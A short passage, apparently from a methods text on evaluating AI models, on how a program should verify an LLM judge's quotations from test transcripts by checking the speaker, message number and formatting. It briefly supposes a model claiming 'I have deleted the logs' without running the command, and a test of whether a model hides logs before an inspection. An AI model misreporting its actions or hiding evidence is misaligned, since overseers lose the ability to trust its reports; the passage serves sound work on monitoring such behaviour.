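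A program that checks a judge's quotations against a transcript should also check who wrote the words. Suppose a simulated manager writes "delete the logs before the inspection" and the model under test refuses. If the judge cites the manager's words as evidence that the model tried to hide something, a search of the whole transcript will still find them. The debate judge who credited a narrator's words to another character made a similar mistake. If each citation names a message, the program can search only that message and confirm that the model under test wrote it. A message number also shows which occurrence the judge means when a phrase is repeated, such as a refusal the model gives five times.

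An exact quotation from the right speaker can still mislead. A model may write "I have deleted the logs" without ever running the command, so the quotation proves only that the model wrote those words. To find out what it did, the reader has to check the record of its tool calls.

The search should also ignore formatting symbols, which the judge in the *TenetBench* study often dropped from its quotations. A link from each highlight to the full message would let the researcher see what came before and after.
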